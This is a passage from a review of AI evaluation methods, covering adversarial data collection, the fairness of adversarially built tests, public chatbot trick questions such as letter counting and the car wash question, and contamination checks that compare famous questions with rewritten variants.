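Another comparison casts doubt on the gains in later rounds. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa that saw only the statements it had to judge, not the passages. Without adversarial training data, it scored at or slightly below chance. With data from all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, only slightly below the 48.9% and 44.4% that RoBERTa scored with the passages. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests were too difficult for the best models of the time. But the result also means that a model could make nearly all of this gain by learning how workers tended to phrase true and false statements, so the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning about the passages.

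The adversarial data did not harm RoBERTa's ordinary scores. Nie and colleagues also ran the inference stress tests. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and its score on antonyms by between 4 and 5 points. Its scores on the other four stress tests changed by less than one point. Writers had used numbers in more than 30% of the questions sampled from each of the first two rounds, so RoBERTa may have improved at what the writers tested most often. That improvement is uncertain, because three rules are enough to score above 80% on the numerical reasoning test.

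### Failures compared with ordinary new questions

When a model improves after training on its failures, it might have improved as much with the same number of ordinary new questions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in an experiment reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write reading questions that would fool the model BERT, questions that would fool the model ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All the groups worked from the same pool of passages for the same base pay, and workers trying to fool a model earned 15 cents extra each time they succeeded. The experiment took seven months and cost about $50,000.

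The researchers then retrained several models on either 11,330 questions that had fooled BERT or an equal number of ordinary questions about the same passages. In the results below, they added each set separately to 23,100 original training questions. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model and training data | Questions that fooled BERT | Older adversarial test | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
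|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original data | 0.0 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 16.8 |
| BERT, with failures added | 39.9 | 15.2 | 47.6 | 21.9 |
| BERT, with ordinary questions added | 33.4 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 30.9 |
| RoBERTa, original data | 7.3 | 15.7 | 61.9 | 47.5 |
| RoBERTa, with failures added | 49.5 | 25.2 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa, with ordinary questions added | 41.5 | 16.1 | 66.6 | 48.0 |

The first column contains new questions that had fooled BERT. BERT's score on them rose from zero to 39.9% after training on failures. Training on ordinary questions instead raised it to 33.4%, so about five-sixths of the improvement didn't depend on training on failures.

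Training on failures had a clear advantage on the older adversarial test, which other researchers had built by trying to fool RoBERTa. On tests that nobody had designed to fool a model, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on 12 existing reading datasets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA. When BERT trained only on the new questions, ordinary questions significantly outperformed adversarial ones on nine of the 12 datasets, and by more than 10 points on six.

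RoBERTa's results with the original data included are closer to what happens when a developer updates a working model. Adding failures lowered its score on ten of the 12 datasets, while adding ordinary questions raised it on eight. Its score on the original task fell only from 73.5% to 72.6%, so a developer who checked only the usual test would have missed the damage elsewhere. BERT started from a much lower level and improved on ten of the 12 datasets with failures, which would have looked like a success for training on failures if it hadn't improved on all 12 with ordinary questions.

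Kiela and colleagues had recommended mixing adversarial and ordinary data, citing an earlier study in which models learned to handle both. The RoBERTa results suggest that mixing protects performance on the ordinary data a developer includes, but may not protect it on other tasks.

One explanation lies in the kinds of questions the workers wrote. Those who could see BERT's answers soon learned what it was good at and avoided it. Of 1,130 validation questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set. These workers also asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning. DROP, an adversarially written test that involves arithmetic, was one of the few outside datasets on which RoBERTa did better after training on questions that had fooled a model than after training on ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random selection of the adversarial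 writers' questions, whether or not they fooled the model, usually made better training data than the successful ones alone. Developers who discard every question their model gets right may therefore be losing useful examples.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round of question writing. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Eric Wallace and three co-authors asked whether many rounds would give a different result. They reasoned that writers have to look for new weaknesses as a model improves, so the questions should eventually cover most of what a task requires.

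To make twenty rounds affordable, they restricted the task to statements about ten passages from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever and the trial of Socrates. Three groups of crowd workers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or did not:

- one group worked without a model;
- one tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed;
- one tried to fool a copy of that model which the researchers retrained after every round.

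Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total, of which about 7,000 survived checking. To create a test independent of all three groups, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without consulting a model. They dropped 21 that crowd workers often labelled differently. People scored 93.2% on this test.

For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best results. Progress with ordinary statements then levelled off, and both kinds of adversarial data gave better results. By round 20, the model trained on statements from the third group scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on statements written against the unchanging model scored in between.

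Wallace and colleagues then tried the same data on ALBERT, a newer model that had not been used to collect it. ALBERT scored 69.1% before training on any of the new statements. It reached 83.1% with ordinary statements, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the retrained one. Adversarial statements therefore helped a model they were not written to fool, but their largest gain was 16.7 points, and ordinary statements alone gave 14.0.

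The results of the two studies conflict less than their conclusions. In both, models trained on a small amount of adversarial data did worse than models trained on ordinary data when the tests were not written to fool a model. In the later rounds of Wallace and colleagues' study, adversarial data became more effective than ordinary data, probably because the adversarial statements became more varied. Those written against the retrained model were longer and grammatically more complex, and their complexity rose with each round, while the ordinary statements changed little.

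The tests also measured different things. Wallace and colleagues' specialists wrote test statements about the same ten passages the models had trained on, with roughly 700 training statements per passage. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, and the passages came from Natural Questions, only one of their 12 outside datasets. In Wallace and colleagues' study, twenty rounds taught a model much more about the ten passages, but on HANS and part of MNLI, the models trained on the three sets of statements were about as accurate as the model they had started with.

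The researchers stopped after round 20 because progress was slowing. In theory, retraining on failures can stall, which could explain the slowdown, but the writers may also have been running out of questions to ask about ten passages.

### Why a falling fooling rate shows little

In the twenty-round study, writers found the retrained model increasingly hard to fool, while the fooling rate for the fixed model stayed roughly level. The retrained model also improved on the specialists' test but not on HANS or MNLI, so a developer could not have judged from the fooling rate how far the gain in robustness extended. The rate would also fall if the model had merely learned the tricks that this group of writers liked to use.

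The fooling rate also depends on the writers. It varied between rounds even for the fixed model, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to differences between workers. Pay, time limits and the number of attempts allowed can also affect it.

Adversarial NLI has the same problem. The share of attempts that produced a verified error fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2. Between the two rounds the organisers retrained on the round 1 data, but they also switched from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa and doubled the limit on attempts, which let persistent writers add more failed attempts to the total. In round 3 the model had more adversarial training than before, but the rate rose slightly, to 8.6%, because the organisers added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts. For Wikipedia passages, the kind of text the model had already been trained on, the rate continued to fall, to 6.9%.

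In a fairer comparison, the same writers would try to fool the old and new versions of a model under the same rules, without knowing which was which. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of text and tricks they used.

### Whether questions chosen to fool one model are fair to others

Questions that fool one model are biased against that model when it is compared with another. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied AFLite, an algorithm that makes a test harder by removing examples that are easy for an adversary model. They used 18 different models in turn as the adversary. Stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for the other models too. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and a similar reading test, all the models' scores also fell, but the adversary's fell disproportionately.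 Wallace and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) for a related concern, that question writers may concentrate on a narrow set of unusual examples that are hard for models to learn.

The bias can reverse a ranking of models. Besides AddSent, Jia and Liang tested a method that searched for strings of nonsense words to distract a particular model. They compared two models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

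| F1 score | Match-LSTM | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| Nonsense chosen to distract Match-LSTM | 7.6 | 57.1 |
| Nonsense chosen to distract BiDAF | 58.4 | 4.8 |

Whichever model was not the target appears far better. The grammatical AddSent distractors were much less specific to the model they targeted. They lowered the targeted model's score by 41 to 44 points and the other model's by 35 to 39.

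Retesting an updated model on its predecessor's failures favours the update for the same reason, since it is in effect a different model. For instance, in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa, given the same original training as BERT, correctly answered 7.3% of the questions that had fooled BERT.

Kiela and colleagues had replied to this objection in a paper published some months before Phang and colleagues' results. They propose using several models with different architectures as targets, and they began a fourth round of inference questions on Dynabench with two target models. They also advise testing models on every earlier round and on good fixed tests, not only on the latest questions. They note that results on Adversarial NLI had not differed dramatically between models. They accept that nobody can include models that don't exist yet, and call this "a very valid criticism", but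 they argue that a group of good models should be a reasonable approximation to future ones.

Using several targets helps only if they have different weaknesses. The targets in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI were all RoBERTa models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. RoBERTa trained on all three rounds still scored 1.8 and 3.9 points below another model, XLNet, on the tests from those two rounds, although it did better than XLNet on ordinary inference questions. A more varied group of targets would spread this disadvantage more evenly, but they would all still have it against any model outside the group, including their own successors.

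Test writers can avoid the problem by not consulting a model, as Wallace and colleagues' specialists did. Jia and Liang also tried adding one of the approved sentences at random, rather than the most damaging one. This version of the test was easier, but all 16 models still did much worse than on ordinary questions, with F1 scores between 30 and 56.

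## Observations of chatbots after a trick question becomes public

When a company updates a chatbot, outsiders have no copy trained without the famous question for comparison, so they have to infer what changed from the answers alone. The best-documented attempts concern one question about counting letters and another about washing a car.

### Strawberry, blueberry and cranberry

In 2024, users noticed that leading chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is tokenisation. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into chunks called tokens, such as "straw" and "berry", and turns each into numbers that don't directly show its spelling.

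When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users reported that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT's router, which decides whether a stronger or a weaker model answers, had been broken at the time. Repeated tests of ten models used programming interfaces, where the tester, not a router, chooses the model. Nine of the models counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly in all 100 runs. Most also counted the b's in "blueberry" correctly in all 274 runs, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong.

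Tokenisation can't fully explain this, because the models that passed also read text as tokens. One user typed blueberry in ways that split single letters into separate tokens, and GPT-5 still found three b's. The router can't explain it either, since GPT-5 Chat failed when testers called it directly. Random variation explains its occasional correct answers on blueberry, but not a perfect record on one word and a poor record on the other.

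The contrast is what one would expect if GPT-5 Chat had seen the strawberry question and its answer in training. OpenAI might have added them deliberately, or they might have come from ordinary web pages, since the question was famous by then. Alternatively, blueberry may have been harder for this model. Scores on both words from before strawberry became famous would help distinguish between these explanations. The strawberry answers of models that passed on both words need not reflect a narrow fix.

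On 28 April 2026, OpenAI announced on X that "at long last" ChatGPT could count the r's in strawberry. GPT-5 Chat had already done so 100 times out of 100 the previous August, so the announcement probably doesn't mark the date of any fix. A user replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry", which has three. A journalist for TechRadar asked GPT-5.5 the same question and got two (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s*, 2026). The technology site 9to5Google repeatedly got one.

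Both outlets raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the strawberry answer, so that certain words trigger a fixed reply. The cranberry failures don't establish this, because they would look the same if the model had learned the strawberry answer in training. Without cranberry scores from earlier versions, nobody can tell whether its letter counting had improved. The failures do suggest that whatever ChatGPT had learned was very narrow, since cranberry also has three r's and a model that answered "three" for any berry would have passed.

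A few days later, an anonymous blogger reported the opposite mistake in *How many e are in strawberry* (smileplease, 2026). In the blogger's tests, ChatGPT counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but repeatedly found three e's in the word, which has one. This looks like a model repeating the answer to the well-known question about r's. The evidence comes only from one person's chats, and the blogger admits confusing the two letters while testing.

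### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up by the company Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

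OpenAI also announced in April that ChatGPT now got this question right. 9to5Google got the correct answer when it tried the question, but TechRadar's journalist, using GPT-5.5, still got the advice to walk. Random variation, routing or a gradual rollout could each explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recommended walking. Gemini and Grok both answered that the car had to come too, and Grok added that the question had become a popular test. Grok must have recognised the question from training or a web search, so its correct answer is weak evidence that it would notice a similar problem in an unfamiliar question.

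Instructions given with the question can also change the answer completely. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six conditions. Some system prompts included STAR, a job-interview coaching framework that makes the model set out the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| System prompt | Runs recommending driving |
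|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
| Role, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

In the condition with only the role and STAR, all 17 correct responses described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. A company could therefore turn a complete failure into a complete success without retraining the model, and users would see only that the answer had changed.

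That success may not hold with a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the short STAR prompt, and it recommended driving in all 20 runs and then in all 100 runs of a repeat. When Jo placed the STAR steps inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk" before reaching the conclusion that the car had to be there. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before reasoning.

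These are small studies of a single question, and Jo developed the product. The follow-up used a system prompt in every condition, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.6 had become better at the question without one.

### Right answers that ignore the car

A model might answer "drive" because it accounts for the fact that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to favour driving. To test which explanation was right, Li and colleagues changed the question so that walking became the right answer, since someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need the car.

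Researchers first calculated how strongly seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, preferred "walk" to "drive". They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop. A model that fully took the car into account would prefer driving to the car wash just as strongly at short distances as at long ones. None of the seven did. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and mentioning the car wash only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The results were similar for questions about filling a fuel tank and replacing a flat tyre.

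Six of the models recommended walking 100 metres to the car wash, however the researchers worded the question, and did not switch to driving until the distance was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always recommended driving because it had little preference for walking, even to get coffee 10 metres away. OpenAI had released this model in August 2025, six months before the question spread, so it can't have learned the answer from the publicity. When Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 142 other questions with hidden constraints, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy, 70.6%. A model can therefore answer a famous trick question correctly without being retrained on it or being good at similar questions.

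For a more careful comparison, the researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions. They drafted the text with help from Claude. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the need for a more cautious choice, because a person can carry a lamp. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the preferred action. Ten models then chose between the two actions, seven times for each version. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

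S = p(cautious choice when the constraint applies) − p(cautious choice when it doesn't).

If a model always makes the cautious choice, it correctly answers every question that has a constraint, but its selectivity is zero. The table gives results for four of the ten models.

| | Cautious choice, constraint applies | Cautious choice, no constraint | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
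| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on questions with a constraint but fourth on selectivity. All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so testing them only on questions with a constraint would have made them all look better. The human figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

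The results also show that a single failure proves little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 20 of Jo's runs without a system prompt, but chose correctly 94% of the time on CORE-100 scenarios where a constraint applied. The car wash question belongs to an unusually difficult group, in which some object has to be at the destination. The 14 models averaged 61.5% on this group in the researchers' broader set of questions, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of hidden constraint.

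Li and colleagues also found that most prompt fixes did little for selectivity. Of 12 planned comparisons, covering three prompts on four models, only one showed a benefit. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the broader set by 9 points but didn't improve its selectivity on CORE-100. Jo's prompts may therefore have worked partly by making Claude more inclined to say "drive". However, all 20 correct responses in the first batch of Jo's follow-up mentioned that the car had to be there, which suggests the prompt did more than that.

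### Traps that require the model to object

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 related questions, each hiding an impossible step among irrelevant numbers. For example, a user might want help planning to carry water in a slotted spoon. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and declines to carry out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 54.8% of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 45.5%, and eight of the models on less than 30%. Because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong reasoning model had failed, these rates don't show how often models fail this way in everyday use.

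Comparing successive versions of a model is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.4. The questions were new, so fixing only the original car wash question is unlikely to explain a rise as large as Claude's. The comparison could still be unfair to a version that resembles the model Wu and colleagues used for screening.

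DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4% of these traps. One reason may be that CORE-100 offers two labelled choices, whereas here the model has to object to the user's plan unprompted. DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised the trap but went along with the request anyway in a third of its responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 21.7%.

Wu and colleagues found that adding a short instruction improved results substantially, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' findings. Differences between the tests may explain this. Every one of Wu and colleagues' questions contains a trap, so an instruction that makes a model treat more questions as tricks will raise its score. On CORE-100, however, a model that finds constraints in every question loses selectivity.

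### An accusation of patching, later withdrawn

Accusations of patching predate both questions. In January 2022, Gary Smith (2022), an economist who often criticises claims about AI, asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got both yes and no answers. He asked twice more on 18 March and was advised against it both times. Between 18 and 19 March, the answers to several other questions went from evasive to correct, including one on whether to grade students with random numbers. Smith had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data, and he concluded that people were correcting the answers by hand.

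The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the accusation in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). He later added a correction, after OpenAI told a reporter that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers" and Smith accepted that he was mistaken. Random variation is a likely explanation for the overnight changes. When one of Gelman's readers asked GPT-3 several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, the answers ranged from "a match" to saying that either would work. An unannounced update might explain the changes since January. OpenAI's denial concerned the editing of answers, not whether questions like Smith's might enter the training data for a later model.

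### Marcus and Davis against the optimists

In 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of language models, published examples of GPT-3 failing at everyday reasoning. In one, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 continues with a story about a cremation company. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander retested six of the failures on a newer version of GPT-3, which answered four correctly.

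Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only failures can't reveal deterioration, so in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) they reran their whole collection. The success rate had risen only from 45% of 157 tests to 50% of 80, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-3 had also got worse on some questions. In 2020 it had correctly worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, seven remain, but in the rerun it answered five. Davis and Marcus marked their own examples on a strict scale, and answers still varied between runs. They rated one answer about mixing fruit juices as flawed, although Alexander had got a clearly correct answer to the same prompt.

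Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but argued that the general problems remained because the models still lacked an internal model of how the world works. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI had added his examples to the training data, which outsiders couldn't check because the company kept that data secret. In December 2024, he wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that the published examples were "presumably in the training set" and that none of the broader weaknesses had been "remotely robustly solved".

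The secrecy of training data is a good reason not to treat a correct answer to a published question as proof of a skill. Marcus makes this point in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things* and recommends documenting many errors instead of relying on any single example. But secrecy isn't evidence that a developer patched an answer, and Marcus can only say that this "presumably" happened.

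*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that GPT-3 solved most of the problems on which Marcus had faulted GPT-2, and that GPT-4 then solved most of his list for GPT-3. Either general progress or training on his lists would produce this pattern. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he claimed that the next update would usually fix particular minor problems. He and Marcus disagreed mainly about how to interpret such failures and fixes.

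In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Gelman gives a reason to expect broader improvement. He argues that when a critic shows that a chatbot can't do something its developer claimed, many skilled people start working on the problem. They patch the published question and also try to build "something more general", so a claim that was false one year may be true the next. Gelman doesn't test whether these efforts succeed.

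His post includes two of the examples Smith had used against chatbots. In one, a chess variant swaps the bishops and knights and also swaps how they move, which leaves the game unchanged. OpenAI's o1 model had discussed it as a new and complex game. A reader reported that GPT-5.2 identified the trick immediately in thinking mode. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in fast mode but corrected itself in thinking mode. The other example is noughts and crosses on a grid rotated by 90 degrees. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that one rotation before the game starts makes no difference. These readers were reusing published puzzles, and one pointed out that Gemini might have found the answer online.

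CORE-100 comes closer to testing new versions of the kind of problem Marcus and Davis described, because its scenarios require practical and physical reasoning and the set was new when researchers tested the models. The ten models chose correctly between 80% and 100% of the time when a hidden constraint applied, and between 61% and 88% when it didn't. The best model was about as selective as the human raters. These results are hard to explain if developers have only fixed published examples, and they support Gelman's expectation that some fixes are general.

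Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell for nearly half of Wu and colleagues' traps, which also supports Marcus's claim that the weaknesses persist. Models newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may do better on both tests, but the questions are now public, so a higher score would raise the same doubts as ChatGPT's success with the strawberry question.

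## Comparisons of known questions with newly written variants

A model can answer a well-known question correctly through skill or from memory. To tell which, researchers compare its scores on well-known questions with its scores on new ones that match them. If the new questions are equally hard and the model hasn't seen them, a lower score on them suggests that familiarity explains some of its success on the well-known ones.

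What a score gap between the known and new questions means depends on how the researchers made the new ones. If they change only the numbers, the method stays the same but the old answer is usually wrong. If they change only the words, the old answer is still right, so a model that recognises the question can repeat that answer. Some researchers change a condition so that the usual solution no longer applies, so the model also has to detect the change.

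### New numbers in old problems

The best-known early comparisons used GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. GSM1k (2024) is a set of new problems that people wrote to match it. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little difference. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable details. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues point out in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026) that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled such templates well.

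Nezhurina and colleagues found much larger effects with a problem of their own. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times with every type of prompt. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models scored below 40%.

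The same models did well on easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer. So they didn't fail because they struggled with the arithmetic or with reading the numbers. One set of small numbers is also unlikely to make the problem harder than another. But the problem was new, so these failures show an unreliable method rather than memorisation.

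The evidence for memorisation comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, after the researchers had published the problem in May. The model answered almost every version correctly, including one about Bob instead of Alice, but did much worse on a related problem that the researchers had not yet published. In one version of that problem, Alice has three sisters, her brother Bob has six brothers, and the model has to work out how many brothers Alice has.

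To check whether training could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the published problem, mixed with ordinary instruction data. The model's accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions of the published problem. It also did well on the version about Bob, but still did poorly on the related problem. This clearly demonstrates training away in a fairly modern language model.

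The comparison doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained on the known problem. That problem had been public for only a few weeks when the model came out, which left little time for it to enter the training data. The related problem may also be harder, because the model has to combine facts about two people. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also had different average scores on the two problems.

The researchers also tested reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. They used a version of the problem about male and female friends instead of siblings, because the original was already public. The table compares some of the results with scores on MATH-500, a standard set of much harder mathematics problems.

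| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Most of these models did far better than conventional ones, but their accuracy still varied widely depending on the numbers in the problem. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, which averaged above 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, and whose accuracy varied little. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that these models might have seen similar problems in training. If contamination could explain any high score, the test can reveal a weakness but can't confirm that a model has overcome it. All of these models came out by early 2025, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

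### The same logic in different words

Another way to hold difficulty steady is to replace a puzzle's words while keeping its logic fixed. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, did this with two famous puzzles, "Einstein" and "Zebra", in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. They wrote 19 variants of each puzzle and scored each model on the percentage of the solution grid's 25 cells it filled in correctly. Random guessing would give 20%.

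On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect. When the researchers replaced all five categories, for instance swapping drinks for hobbies, both models fell almost to the level of guessing. They did about as badly when the categories stayed the same and only the items changed, for instance from "yellow" to "azure". DeepSeek-R1 still did well with two categories replaced, but its scores fell when more were replaced. Someone who worked through the clues would find all these versions about equally hard, so the drops are good evidence that the models relied on familiar words.

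On the Zebra puzzle, seven of the nine models did better when Beyer and Reed kept the original items but worded the clues more uniformly. GPT-4o mini scored 97% on this version, the highest result for any form of the puzzle. Scores then fell as they replaced more categories. Rewriting a well-known question can evidently make it easier as well as harder, even for a model that has probably seen the original many times.

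### Riddles with a changed condition

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, went further by changing the conditions of classic riddles, often making them trivial. They collected 25 puzzles, mostly from Wikipedia, online forums and brainteaser collections, and wrote 149 variants by hand. In one classic puzzle, the solver must measure out four litres using jugs of other sizes. In one variant, a jug already contains four litres, so no pouring is needed.

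The study tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and five smaller open models. The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. The table gives the results on the variants.

| Model | Variants solved, out of 149 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48% |
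| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 30% |
| InternLM | 40 | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22% |

With 149 questions, chance could move o3's score by about eight percentage points in either direction, and probably by more because variants of the same puzzle resemble each other. The differences among the top three models are therefore too small to rank them by.

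The researchers use "phantom recall" for cases where a model confidently gives a remembered solution that no longer fits. In one classic riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of gunmen and a room full of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions because they must be dead. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still recommended the lions' room on the grounds that the animals would be dead or too weak to hurt him, which makes sense only for the original riddle.

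Other items are weaker evidence. In the lion variant, the first room is supposed to be the correct choice because its fire is in a fireplace, but the text describes the room as full of "fireplace of raging fires". In another variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The reference answer is that they can't collide, but the models gave the classic answer of 75%. One model's response explicitly treated the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and a careful person might also take it for a misprint.

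Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised the wording when a model gave a valid answer they hadn't intended, which should have removed some ambiguities. They claim that people do much better than models on the variants, but report no human scores. They also tried a stricter prompt that told the open models not to use memorised solutions or make unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points, so the models could solve some of the variants they had failed.

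The researchers also asked whether models had received specific fixes for known puzzles. They conclude that improvements were narrow and often limited to the original wording. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't compare versions of a model from before and after a suspected fix. Classic riddles and their solutions have been online for years, so a model could learn them in pre-training without a specific fix.

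Their own results also include some broader improvement. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, and failed only three that GPT-4o solved. The change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 was more mixed, with the newer model solving 37 variants that the older one had failed but failing 25 that the older one had solved. If developers had only taught their models the original puzzles, o3 probably would not have done twice as well as GPT-4o on the variants.

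### Whether the new questions are harder

People also make mistakes on altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. If an altered riddle also misleads people, a model's lower score on it doesn't by itself show that the model relies unusually heavily on memory.

One remedy is to give both sets of questions to people and subtract their drop from the model's:

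excess gap = (model's known score − model's new score) − (people's known score − people's new score).

When Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to a reading test, the average model lost 39 points and people lost 13. Subtracting the human drop leaves an excess of 26 points for the model. With famous riddles, however, people may have memorised the originals too. Part of their drop would then come from familiarity with the original rather than the difficulty of the variant, and subtracting all of it would make the model look better than it should. People who had never heard the riddle would provide a fairer baseline. Such baselines are rare, although Li and colleagues collected human ratings for the scenarios in their car wash research.

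Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tried to keep difficulty constant with automatic checks. They used 12 pairs of programming problems. One problem in each pair is in the class P, meaning that a known method can solve it in a time that grows manageably with its size. The other is NP-complete, meaning that no such method is known. For example, it is easy to check whether two colours are enough to colour a network's points so that no linked points match, but the same task with three colours is NP-complete.

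One model repeatedly rewrote each problem, trying to make four other models fail. Each rewrite had to keep the correct answers and the complexity class. A reference program had to produce the stated output for every example, and a model outside those four had to solve the rewritten problem. The researchers then compared twelve models' accuracy on the original problems and the final rewrites.

| | Original wording | Final rewrite | Drop |
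|---|---|---|---|
| P problems | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
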